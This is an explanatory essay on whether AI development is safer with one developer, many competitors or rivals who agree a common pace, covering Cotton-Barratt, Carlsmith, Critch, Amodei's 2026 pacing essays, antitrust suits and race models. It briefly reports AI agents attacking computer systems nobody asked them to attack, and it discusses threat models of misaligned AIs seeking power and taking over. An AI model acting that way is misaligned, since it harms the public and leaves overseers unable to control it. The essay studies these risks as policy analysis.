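Owen Cotton-Barratt worries more about the people who control the AI. *AI, centralization, and the One Ring* (Cotton-Barratt, 2024) compares a single successful AGI project to the ring in Tolkien's *The Lord of the Rings*, which corrupts anyone who uses it. Cotton-Barratt explains how power can corrupt without magic. People behave decently partly because others reward them for it and punish them when they don't. Since constantly faking good motives is tiring and risky, many people end up having them. Someone with enough power escapes these pressures. Nobody can punish them, and their staff hide bad news from them. People who will do wrong to gain power are also more likely to have it.

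Cotton-Barratt notes that people wouldn't hand control of the universe to any AI they know how to build, but they wouldn't hand it to an ordinary person either. Society still works reasonably well because it consists of many people with roughly similar power who depend on one another. He also thinks there is something wrong with living at the mercy of someone else, even someone kind, just as it is bad to be the slave of a benevolent master.

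He thinks having three projects instead of one would remove much of the danger. The projects would have to compete for customers, and the AI they sold would make those customers more capable and harder to exploit. Customers could then demand strong evidence that an AI wasn't secretly loyal to its developer. If one project behaved badly, the others could join with the rest of society to punish it. These protections would fail if the three projects colluded.

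Cotton-Barratt calls his essay deliberately one-sided and allows that a single project may still be the best option. A regulated developer would also be less insulated than he assumes, as long as courts and inspectors could actually punish it. But of the arguments for competition, his depends least on guesses about how future AI will behave. It would apply even to a perfectly obedient AI, perhaps more strongly, because such an AI would never refuse a bad order.

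### Where supporters of competition disagree

These arguments would lead to quite different policies. Brin wants a register of capable AIs, with a penalty for any that stay off it. Naam wants almost everyone to have access, and if that comes through downloadable models, many users will never register anything. Three companies might be enough for Cotton-Barratt, but they would hardly provide the broad access Naam wants. If one of the three released a powerful model for anyone to download, Naam would probably be pleased, but Buterin would want to know whether it helped attackers more than defenders.

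They also disagree about how much work it takes to keep a balance. Millidge expects coalitions to form against a leader because it is in everyone else's interest. Buterin thinks people have to keep working at it, and Brin would give some of the work to a regulator. Brin and Cotton-Barratt disagree about who does the checking. Brin relies mainly on AIs because he thinks people will be too slow, while Cotton-Barratt relies on customers, citizens and institutions as well as on the rival projects. If Brin is right about speed, Cotton-Barratt's customers will have to trust their own AIs' reports on what the projects are doing.

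### How people could lose to many AI systems

In 2021, Leopold Aschenbrenner reviewed a report by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith on AI systems that seek power in ways nobody intended. In *Alignment report reviewer questions*, Aschenbrenner (2021) argued that the world already contains dangerous and powerful agents and that competition keeps them in check. He gave the example of China, which he called a misaligned agent with the brainpower of 1.4 billion people and the world's second-largest military. He argued that a rogue AI would face many other AIs, including narrow ones for jobs such as cyber defence. If it still caused havoc, the US Navy could stop shipments of chips to it and missiles could destroy its data centres. He thought it implausible that so many different systems would all fail in the same way, or that American and Chinese military AIs would join forces when their whole purpose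 was to fight each other. Carlsmith replied that a balance of power among AIs may do nothing for people who aren't part of it.

Carlsmith answered by comparing people to chimpanzees, which have almost no say over their future even though no single human rules the world and humans compete with one another all the time. He also imagined a world of very powerful AIs that each try to get as many clicks as possible for a different website. They might hold one another in check indefinitely while people lost all influence and the world filled up with whatever produces clicks.

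For Carlsmith, the question is whether people can stay competitive with the AIs, and he sees two ways they might. They could build AIs that share their aims and are as capable as the ones that don't. If they fail at that, they could still keep misaligned AIs under control by other means, such as better tools or control of the chips. He thinks the first would be excellent if it is possible, but the second looks to him like a temporary fix at best, because the AIs will keep improving. He puts Brin's central idea, having AIs expose one another, in the second category, although he thinks people should try it.

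He also answered Aschenbrenner's other points. All developers draw on the same state of knowledge, so if nobody has worked out how to align very capable AIs, everyone who builds one will build a misaligned one, even if the AIs don't conspire. It may also be hard to use one misaligned AI to fight another. People would need to control the AI they used well enough to get the result they wanted, and they would be tempted to give it more resources and freedom so that it could win.

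An obvious weakness of the chimpanzee comparison is that chimpanzees didn't design humans, whereas people choose how to train AI systems and start out with all the property, armies and power stations. But this head start is an example of Carlsmith's second way, and it's unclear how long it would last. History also gives little reassurance that rivalry among the strong protects the weak. The European powers competed fiercely in the 1880s, but they still agreed on rules for dividing up Africa.

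*What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* offers a more hopeful reply. It argues that powerful agents with conflicting goals nearly always end up cooperating to their mutual benefit, avoiding conflict, or being indifferent, and that none of these outcomes is a catastrophe. The first two would be welcome, but indifference is less comforting because it can still lead to harm. People who clear a forest for farmland, for example, usually have nothing against the chimpanzees they displace.

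In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021), AI researcher Andrew Critch describes how people could lose control even if no AI set out to seize power. He imagines software companies competing to sell AI management assistants. Firms that let the assistants run more of the business make decisions and close deals faster, so they take customers from firms that don't. In time, highly automated companies in mining, construction, power and manufacturing trade mostly with one another, and people can no longer tell what the activity is for. By the time everyone agrees that something has gone wrong, people depend on these companies for basic needs and can't shut them down. The companies keep growing and use up things that people need but machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and eventually oxygen.

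In this story, if one company refuses to automate, another takes its place, so fixing any single AI changes almost nothing. Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that leads to the same result no matter who takes part.

The assistants in the story may well be misaligned, but aligning them would not be enough to protect the air. An AI that served its owners would warn them that they were helping to destroy the air they breathe. If only one owner acted on the warning, though, that owner would lose business to the others and the air would get no better. The owners would need an agreement that bound all of them, like the agreements countries make on pollution. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* suggests that AIs could help with this too. Each person might have an AI that looked for mutually beneficial deals, negotiated them with other people's AIs and checked that everyone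 kept to them. That could make large agreements much easier to reach, though it assumes that the personal AIs are loyal to their users and about as capable as the companies' AIs.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues extend the worry beyond business in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people tolerably well partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI can do the work more cheaply, these institutions lose a reason to serve them. A state funded by taxes on AI companies may come to resemble an oil-funded state, which can often ignore its citizens. The losses also reinforce one another, because companies that need people less can use their wealth to influence laws that might have protected people. All this can happen without any AI rebelling, and each step may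 look sensible to whoever takes it.

One answer is that people could keep their influence through ownership and votes after they stop working. Pensioners do this now and do not seem powerless. But they live in states that still need younger citizens to work and fight, so their position may not show how a whole population would fare once nobody was needed. Another answer is to keep people useful. Millidge suggests brain–computer interfaces so that people can take part directly in a society of AIs, but the technology is still at an early stage and would have to advance a great deal.

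Merging the developers wouldn't remove the problem either. One company's AI could replace as many workers and soldiers as five companies' AIs. A government that supervised a single developer could more easily slow this replacement, because no competitor would take the business. But that government would also have the most to gain from an army and a civil service that never disobeyed.

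## The case for rivals that agree to slow down

The business owners in Critch's story could save their air only by making an agreement that bound them all. Supporters of the third position want AI developers to make a similar agreement, under which the companies would stay separate but meet the same safety standards and keep to a common pace.

If every developer has to stop for six months to add a safeguard, a company that was two months ahead keeps that lead, and nobody gains by skipping the work. Customers can still leave a company they distrust, and no single owner controls all the strongest AI. Supporters therefore think a common pace could end the race while keeping most of the checks that people like Cotton-Barratt want from competition.

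Whether such an agreement works depends largely on who joins and whether they keep their word. One capable developer outside the agreement could overtake everyone inside it. Members would also be tempted to cheat, since a company that secretly kept working through a common pause would gain a lead. And common standards make the rivals more alike, so they are more likely to fail together.

### The July letter and the September essay

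In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter in favour of pacing the frontier. Amodei (2026), the head of Anthropic, took up the phrase on September 12 in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He says slowing down made little sense in 2023 because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. He compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models are capable enough to be worth studying, and he thinks an extra year or two of work on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. Millidge also stressed learning from real models, but used the point to argue for competition.

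Amodei gives two reasons for changing his mind. He says AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. He was also alarmed when a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

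His plan has three steps, which he says governments and companies need not take strictly in order:

- **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier developer would give a team of outside inspectors continuing access much like an employee's. They would check that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help to assess how it trained its models.
- **Democratic coordination.** Developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law made this difficult.
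- **Global coordination.** The United States and other democracies would seek agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as they could verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators immediately, without waiting for its rivals. These evaluators matter for pacing because much of the race happens out of public view. Someone who tests only finished models cannot tell whether a company is using an unreleased model to build the next one. An evaluator with an office, an access badge and a company laptop has a much better chance of finding out.

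Amodei's precedent is banking, where supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee. But bank supervisors have a regulator's legal powers, while evaluators invited by a company depend on its continued cooperation. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, report that critics questioned how independent the evaluators could be and who would write their standards. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution, a Washington research institute, said that independent auditing would remain "company-controlled" until companies settled and published their commitments. She also thinks regulation will be weaker without scientifically valid ways to test the models. Even an evaluator with full access may lack a reliable test for deception.

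### How rivals and politicians responded

Amodei's competitors replied on the day his essay came out. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI (xAI in some accounts) and Demis Hassabis, co-founder and chair of Google DeepMind, all publicly agreed with his proposals, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). Altman called embedded evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would have them too. He expected progress to remain rapid but thought it should be slower than it could be, and he accepted that monitoring and safety cases would have significant costs.

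This was a striking statement from direct competitors. Still, agreeing that AI should advance more slowly is much easier than agreeing on how slowly, or on how to measure its pace.

Politicians and regulators were less welcoming. Andrew Ferguson chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal agencies that enforce antitrust law. Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, reports his personal view that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for new regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time. Mark (2026), in *Smackdown for AI companies seeking 'antitrust exemption'*, quotes two Republican senators, Ted Cruz and Josh Hawley, who rejected an exemption. Cruz told the companies that if they were about to destroy the world, they should stop. This advice doesn't account for the risk that rivals will overtake a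 company that stops alone.

President Trump dismissed the calls for regulation, but the voluntary accord he and the companies signed on September 29 contains part of what Amodei wanted. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. Companies should monitor their models during training and use, have an internal team check the monitoring, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee make sure the company fixes any problems. They also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. None of these controls limits how fast the companies may advance, and Trump told reporters that AI firms should police themselves.

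### Why a joint speed limit may be illegal

On September 18, six days after the essay, four people who paid for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in California. They want to represent subscribers across the United States. They allege that the companies agreed to slow down together, largely through public statements on September 12, and that slower progress makes a subscription worth less.

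The main American antitrust law, the Sherman Act, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements between competitors, such as fixing prices, dividing up customers or limiting output, regardless of any benefits. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", by examining their actual effects on competition. A company that decides by itself to slow down breaks no antitrust law, and neither do five companies that each decide to do so separately, because neither case involves an agreement.

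Much joint safety work should therefore be fairly easy to defend. If developers share a method for testing whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, they can still compete as hard as before. A joint speed limit is different because its purpose is to make products improve more slowly than they would under competition, and a court might see that as a limit on output.

The companies would presumably answer that the limit saves lives, but American courts have been unreceptive to this kind of defence. In the 1970s the National Society of Professional Engineers forbade its members to compete on price, arguing that cut-price engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court ruled against the society in 1978, holding that the rule of reason does not allow a defence based on the idea that competition itself is harmful. AI developers could try to distinguish their case, for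 instance by arguing that customers want safe models and that common standards help them choose. That argument works better for a shared safety test than for a shared delay.

The plaintiffs also face a difficulty, because they must show that there was an agreement. In 2007 the Supreme Court held that similar behaviour by competitors is not enough by itself. The plaintiffs can also point to public expressions of support, but a chief executive can endorse a rival's essay without promising the rival anything.

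The Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) notes that the plaintiffs do not object to companies asking Congress or the White House for rules. Competitors generally have a right to lobby together, even for laws that would reduce competition. The plaintiffs' lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, shares the fear that AI could escape human control and "kill us all", but he objects to for-profit companies controlling safety through private agreements.

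### What a waiver would change

Amodei had foreseen the problem. He wanted the government to mediate between the companies or at least to issue a "narrow waiver" for certain safety conversations. How much a waiver protected the companies would depend on who granted it. The Justice Department can send companies a business review letter, which tells them whether it currently intends to challenge a plan, and the FTC can give an advisory opinion. A favorable response from either agency would make a government lawsuit less likely, but subscribers could still sue. Congress could pass an exemption that blocked private suits as well.

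Another route is the Defense Production Act, which lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements between competitors for national defence and gives companies that follow them a defence against antitrust claims. The attorney general must first find that no agreement less harmful to competition would serve the purpose. Informal approval gives much less protection. In 1940 the Supreme Court held that oil companies that had jointly bought up surplus gasoline were liable even if federal officials had known and tacitly approved. The president's support for regular meetings under the September accord therefore probably would not protect a speed limit that the companies worked out there.

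Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or a new law. He seems right about most of the measures he mentioned. A company can invite evaluators, monitor its models and write safety cases without an agreement with its rivals. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, also thinks that existing legal avenues leave more room for collective safety work than the argument over a waiver suggests. But a company that wants to slow down only if its competitors do the same needs some assurance from them, and asking for it is legally risky.

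Antitrust specialists were still debating the question in November. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) collects unsigned answers from experts chosen by the Chamber, a business lobby. Most opposed a formal exemption, and many wanted guidance from the agencies instead. One pointed out that industries have long used safety as cover for standards that restrict competition. Another thought the engineers' case might prevent courts from weighing safety against lost competition, and warned that if courts could do so, companies would soon offer other social goals as excuses.

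The companies made little headway with the government. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported an attempt in September to get an exemption through Congress. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, AI companies had also asked federal regulators for a broad exemption, well beyond Amodei's narrow waiver for conversations. The administration called this "moat-digging," meaning that the companies were trying to protect their business from competitors. At least one American official was more open-minded and said that enforcers needed to hear more about the proposed collaborations before deciding whether they were a problem, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*.

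### The November proposals

Amodei returned to the subject on November 30. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) emphasizes legislation, which would avoid much of the antitrust problem because companies could follow a speed limit set by Congress without making a deal with their rivals. The law would also bind a company that preferred not to join.

Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, sets out the five principles:

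- **Risk assessment.** Companies would have to assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and disclose serious incidents.
- **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies or licensed outside organisations would test every frontier model. The government could block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk to the public was unacceptable.
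- **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier developer would have to admit them.
- **A limit on recursive self-improvement.** A much more capable new model would have to wait before the company could use it to improve future models. Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days at first.
- **Pacing.** The law would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the whole industry.

The power to block internal use goes well beyond ordinary product regulation. Without it, a company could comply with every rule on releases and still race in private. Amodei wants a defined administrative process for these decisions so that officials cannot make them secretly or arbitrarily.

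He also wants federal law to set a minimum that states can mostly exceed, and he does not want compliance to shield companies from lawsuits over harm they cause. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees on both points. These positions make it harder to dismiss the proposal as an attempt to get light national rules that would protect the companies from stricter ones.

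Anthropic adopted a 14-day version of the waiting period by itself and put off training its next model from November to January. It had also begun working with embedded evaluators.

A federal law still looked some way off at the start of December. Although Hawley would not give the companies an exemption, he and the Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal had pressed in September for a vote on their own AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Two weeks later, Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, found it unclear whether senators would even introduce a bipartisan bill before the election. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January. Chuck Schumer, their leader in the Senate, has promised through a spokesperson to make AI a top priority. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs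 at Columbia University, expects the administration to veto anything they pass. Shobita Parthasarathy, who teaches public policy at the University of Michigan, thinks some Republicans may now be willing to cooperate.

### A few companies writing the rules

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, objects that an agreement between leading developers would concentrate power. A handful of companies in one country would decide what counts as safe and how fast everyone may advance. If AI matters as much as they say, Gomez argues, a small group with similar commercial interests should not write its rules "behind an antitrust waiver". The companies could gain a monopoly over the rules even while staying separate. An agreement would also weaken Cotton-Barratt's protections, which depend on the projects not colluding.

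Gomez has a commercial interest in this, as the head of a smaller competitor, but Ferguson makes much the same complaint about barriers to entry. The suspicion that the proposals protect a lead is more plausible for the whole package than for the speed limit alone, which gives slower companies time to catch up. Large companies can more easily afford testing and licensing. Amodei also wants a crackdown on distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one. He has security reasons for this, but distillation is also one of the cheaper ways to catch up.

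Legislation addresses part of the objection, since elected politicians would vote on the rules in public and smaller companies could argue against them. Congress could also exempt developers whose models were well below the frontier. The leading companies would still have a great deal of influence, because they know the most about the technology and officials would depend on them for information. Publishing the standards and having people from outside the industry write the tests would reduce this advantage but not remove it.

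### Whether the industry can police itself

The media scholar Dave Karpf and writers in the *Washington Monthly* have objected that the industry cannot police itself. Amodei largely agrees, and wrote in November that nobody should trust self-regulation as a complete solution, because one company's defection could endanger the public even if all the others behaved safely.

He nevertheless thinks competition can encourage caution, which he calls a "Race to the Top". When people choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. He says that after a few candidates have done this, other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. This is plausible, since the 1,100 signatures in July suggest that many of the people AI companies want to hire care about pacing. But the evidence is a chief executive's recollection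 of his own company's good influence. Mowshowitz adds that candidates may exaggerate how much a practice mattered to them to seem a good fit.

Amodei concedes that the approach works better for the leading company and that being in the lead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz considers this a poor trade because he thinks even Anthropic's standards are far from adequate. If he is right, rivals could copy them all and still be unsafe. The mechanism also seems better suited to inexpensive practices than to delay. A company can hire an evaluator and keep its place in the market, but it might lose its business if it paused for a year.

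The events of 2026 offer evidence for both sides. Competition didn't stop four leading companies from saying openly that they should go more slowly, and Anthropic accepted some delay without a promise that others would do the same. But the companies acted individually and did not agree on a common speed limit. It is hard to know how much of that was reluctance. They were sued within a week of discussing the idea in public, so even companies that sincerely wanted a binding agreement had good reason to hesitate. A better test would be whether they supported a specific speed limit or lobbied to weaken it once Congress was ready to vote.

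### How long a slowdown can last without China

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, supports embedded evaluators, mandatory testing and waiting periods but thinks they would gain far too little time. His group used a model of AI progress to estimate how much the waiting periods would delay two milestones: AI that can do all AI research, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work.

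| Waiting period for each new model | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60–90 days | about 2 months | about 3.5–5 months |
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |

These are middle estimates from a very wide range. The figures for 60 to 90 days also assume, generously, that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Lifland uses the same method to estimate the effect of Anthropic's postponed training run at only two or three days, though he thinks that is slightly too low.

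The delays are small partly because research continues during the wait. Suppose researchers work twice as fast with their current model as they would without AI, and three times as fast with the new one. In a 75-day wait, they do work that would take 150 days without AI, instead of 225. Once they can use the new model, they make up the missing 75 days' worth in 25 days. The wait therefore delays them by 25 days rather than 75, although they lose time again with each later model.

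Lifland would prefer to cap the computing power that companies may use for AI research. Amodei would rather block models that reach certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety. A cap is easier to check, because inspectors can count chips and hours, whereas people will argue about whether a model is safe enough. But it is cruder, because it restricts harmless research as well as dangerous research.

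Their larger disagreement is about how much time safety requires. Amodei thinks a year or two would help greatly. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, and that the American lead over China is nowhere near long enough. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. He would resume only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as the United States could manage without losing.

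Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build the most powerful AI first and the world would have to wait for its benefits. He would protect the American lead by blocking sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, cutting off Chinese access to data centres abroad, and guarding model weights. This could allow a longer domestic slowdown, but Amodei hopes for a year or two, and the lead over China appears to be only three months, judging by public models. Strict export controls might also make China less willing to sign the agreement that a longer slowdown would need.

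Amodei wants such agreements and ranks them by difficulty. A ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the easiest. Testing before release would be harder, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement harder still, and a broad slowdown or pause the hardest. He argues that each country would lose little strategic advantage by going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast", and compares this to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side able to deter the other. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute considers the necessary cooperation "highly unrealistic" in the current state of the world.

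The two governments have at least taken a modest first step, a hotline for reporting AI incidents. A limit on the pace of AI development would require much more of them. During the Cold War, each side could use satellites to count many of the other's missile silos. Satellite images can reveal a data centre, but they can't show whether the computers inside are being used to answer customers' questions or to design the next model.

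## What mathematical models say about AI races

Supporters of a single developer and supporters of a common pace agree that competition makes AI companies hurry. Economists and political scientists have built mathematical models to work out when this is true and how much the number of competitors matters. Most of these models are games in which each developer decides how careful to be, knowing that the others are deciding too. The usual solution is an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no developer could do better by changing only its own.

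### A race in miniature

In a simple made-up model, *n* equal developers race to build a very powerful AI system. Each spends a share *x* of its budget on speed and the rest on safety. A developer's chance of winning equals its share of total spending on speed, and the winner's system fails with probability *x*.

Suppose also that only a safe win pays. If one developer raises its *x* by a tiny amount *d*, its chance of winning grows by a proportion *d*(*n* − 1)/(*nx*), while the chance that its system is safe shrinks by a proportion *d*/(1 − *x*). In equilibrium the two are equal:

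(*n* − 1)/(*nx*) = 1/(1 − *x*), so *x* = (*n* − 1)/(2*n* − 1).

Now suppose that a failure costs every developer, winner or loser, as much as a safe win is worth. If one developer chooses *y* while the rest choose *x*, its expected payoff is

[*y* − 2*y*² − (*n* − 1)*x*²] / [*y* + (*n* − 1)*x*].

Setting the derivative with respect to *y* to zero, and then setting *y* equal to *x*, gives *n*(1 − 4*x*) = 1 − (*n* + 1)*x*, so *x* = (*n* − 1)/(3*n* − 1).

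| Developers | Risk of failure if only a safe win pays | Risk if a failure also costs every developer |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 20% |
| 3 | 40% | 25% |
| 5 | 44% | 29% |
| 10 | 47% | 31% |

Fear of a shared disaster makes developers more careful, but not enough to stop them from racing. Each extra developer also tends to add less risk. Going from two developers to five adds about ten percentage points of risk, while going from five to ten adds only two or three.

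With one developer, both formulas give *x* = 0. A lone developer is bound to win, so it devotes everything to safety and never builds anything. This happens only because the example has no penalty for delay, so the result isn't evidence that a monopoly would be safe.

### What rivals know about each other

The best-known model of an AI race is *Racing to the Precipice*, which Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published in 2016. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its performance is its capability minus its safety. The team with the highest performance always wins, and its safety level is the chance that its AI works without disaster. As *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out, a disaster in this model leaves every team with nothing.

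Suppose two teams know that the leader is ahead by 0.2, and each cares only about winning. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5, its rival can win by dropping just below 0.3. That gives the rival almost a 30% chance of a safe win, which is better than losing. To be sure of winning, the leader must cut its own safety to 0.2, because the rival then can't overtake it even with no safety at all. The risk of disaster is then 80%. If the rival values the leader's safe victory half as much as its own, the leader can choose a safety level of 0.4 and still win, and the risk falls to 60%. Armstrong and his co-authors call the degree of hostility between teams "enmity".

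"Racing to the Precipice" finds that more teams and more enmity between them can both increase the danger of an AI disaster. Surprisingly, the danger also increases when teams know more about one another's capabilities, and even about their own.

That last result depends partly on the rule that the best performer always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) relaxes this rule for a race between two states. In its model, performing better raises a state's chance of winning without guaranteeing it, and a parameter called decisiveness sets the size of the effect. A lead of 0.2 gives a 55% chance of winning when decisiveness is 1 and a 98% chance when it is 20.

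Races are usually more dangerous when they are more decisive, meaning that a small lead is worth more. States that learn each other's capabilities may discover that they are far apart and relax, or that they are close and cut safety drastically. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that races are safer when capabilities are public than when they are private, unless the race is highly decisive. The older result, that public knowledge makes races more dangerous, therefore looks like a special case, though perhaps an important one if a small lead in AI really is worth a great deal.

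A big lead isn't always reassuring either. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary draft, models two rivals who learn over time and decide in each period whether to use a risky technology or wait until they understand it better. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard has little hope of winning, the laggard waits and the race is safer than a close one. A very hostile laggard that is not too far behind may gamble on an unsafe version, and the leader may then take more risks too. In that case, the danger falls if the laggard catches up. Export controls that keep a capable rival slightly behind could therefore make it more reckless, which is a drawback of Amodei's plan to protect the American lead over China.

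### Why two might be the worst number

*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025) presents a model in which extra competitors make everyone safer. The economist Mattias Polborn assumes that every player ends up with a working technology and chooses how loosely to restrain it. Looser restraints make a technology more powerful in the contest for a prize, but also more likely to cross an unknown threshold and cause a catastrophe that hits everyone. The risk of catastrophe depends only on the loosest restraints any player chooses, so a player that is more careful than its rivals loses ground without making anyone safer.

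Polborn gives a formula for the risk in the safest equilibrium when risk rises steadily as restraints loosen:

risk = 1 / [1 + *N*²(1 + π/*N*) / ((*N* − 1)απ)].

Here *N* is the number of players, π is the value of winning divided by the loss from a catastrophe, and α measures how much the contest favours the strongest technology. If π is 0.1 and α is 3, the risk of catastrophe is 6.7% with two players and 4.5% with five. Raising α to 30 increases the risk to 42% with two players and 32% with five.

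Polborn's model differs from the small example in that a developer's carelessness endangers that developer whether or not it wins. In the example, carelessness matters only if the careless developer wins, which becomes less likely as the field grows. Adding competitors to Polborn's model doesn't reduce the danger a developer faces from its own carelessness, but it does reduce the benefit of being careless, because a slightly stronger technology is less likely to beat nine rivals than one.

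Polborn's model seems better if several companies release comparable systems, and the other model seems better if the first very capable system decides the race. In Polborn's model, the player who values winning most determines the outcome, and the comparison that favors five players over two holds that player fixed. In practice, a larger field is more likely to include someone extremely reckless, as in the unilateralist's curse. A lone developer would still be safer than two in the model, so it supports having five competitors rather than two, but not competition over monopoly.

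### Two countries

In other models, the race is between governments. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report for the research organisation RAND, models two countries that each choose either a normal pace or an accelerated one that neglects risk. It assumes that exactly one country will build AGI, that both understand the benefits and dangers equally well, and that the country that comes second still gets something.

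Suppose, for illustration, that the first of two countries to build AGI gains 10 and the second gains 4. If neither accelerates, each has an even chance of being first and expects to gain 7. If only one accelerates, it is sure to be first, but accelerated AGI carries extra risks that reduce each country's gain by 2, so it gets 8 and the other gets 2. If both accelerate, their chances are even again and each expects 5. Each country does better by accelerating whatever the other does, so both accelerate and expect 5, when they could have expected 7 if neither had.

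If the extra risks reduce each country's payoff by 4 instead, a country that accelerates alone gets only 6, and neither has a reason to break an agreement to go slowly. But if each expects the other to accelerate, both still will, because each then gets 3 instead of the 0 it would get by going slowly. This fits Abraham and colleagues' main result, that greater perceived danger makes cooperation more stable but doesn't guarantee it. Governments would still have to persuade each other that they both see the danger.

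Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), also written for RAND, reaches a more pessimistic result for the United States and China. Cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but in the basic game the two countries sabotage each other instead. Adding new "wonder weapons", repeated play or the option of a first strike makes the outcome worse. Cooperation can become possible when the model includes risks, such as misalignment and misuse, that accumulate for both countries.

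### Splitting a fixed pool of resources

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) makes different assumptions from Polborn's earlier work and therefore reaches the opposite conclusion about having more competitors. In its model, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while safety delays AGI but lowers the chance of "doom", the paper's word for an existential catastrophe.

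The industry has a fixed pool of resources, so a new firm takes its chips and researchers from the others. When more firms share the pool, the industry moves more of it from safety to speed. AGI therefore arrives sooner, and the chance of doom once it arrives is higher.

Much of a firm's gain from speed is its rivals' loss. A single firm with all the industry's money has no rivals, so extra speed only helps it finish sooner. If two firms each have half the money, either can improve its chance of winning by moving money from safety to speed. When both do this, their chances return to where they started, but each spends less on safety. In the small example, if the industry has $100 billion and a firm gains only from a safe win, two firms together spend $33 billion on speed, and ten together spend $47 billion.

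Splitting the pool could also do harm that isn't counted in the example. Each firm in the two-firm race has about $33 billion for safety, compared with about $5 billion in the ten-firm race. If a firm's safety research protects only its own system, the winner of the ten-firm race has done far less of it. Firms could reduce this loss by sharing safety research, but they would still have an incentive to hurry.

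The most striking result is that above a critical market size, firms keep racing even though the expected value of achieving AGI is negative. With fewer firms, each expects to benefit from AGI on average. In an article from her policy school, UChicago Harris (2026), Dziuda explains that firms in the larger market keep racing because a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it raced, so it may as well race and hope to win.

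The small example has a similar turning point if a failure harms every developer as much as a safe win benefits the winner. If a safe win is worth 1, two developers each expect to gain 0.20, three expect no gain or loss, and five each expect to lose 0.14. All five would be better off if nobody built the system. But each stays in the race, because quitting would raise its expected loss to 0.27. The other four would still race, with a 27% risk of failure, and the developer that quit would have no chance of winning.

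If the harm from a failure is *L* times the value of a safe win, the turning point in the example comes at 2 + 1/*L* developers. That is twelve developers if *L* is 0.1, and barely more than two if *L* is 10. Nobody can reliably measure *L*, so it is hard to say whether today's three leading companies are above or below the real turning point.

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, finds a similar trap with only two competing governments. In the model, the chance that AI is aligned starts near zero and rises with time spent on safety research, but each government fears that the other will deploy first. Under some conditions, which Tan calls the "suicide region", both deploy AI early even though they expect to lose by doing so.

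This may explain why some executives warn about AI while spending billions to build it. Bueno de Mesquita adds that firms may sincerely want rules for the whole industry, because a rule that binds everyone relieves them of the pressure to cut safety. The model can't show whether the chief executives who welcomed Amodei's proposals in September had this motive or, as their critics suspect, wanted to keep out smaller competitors.

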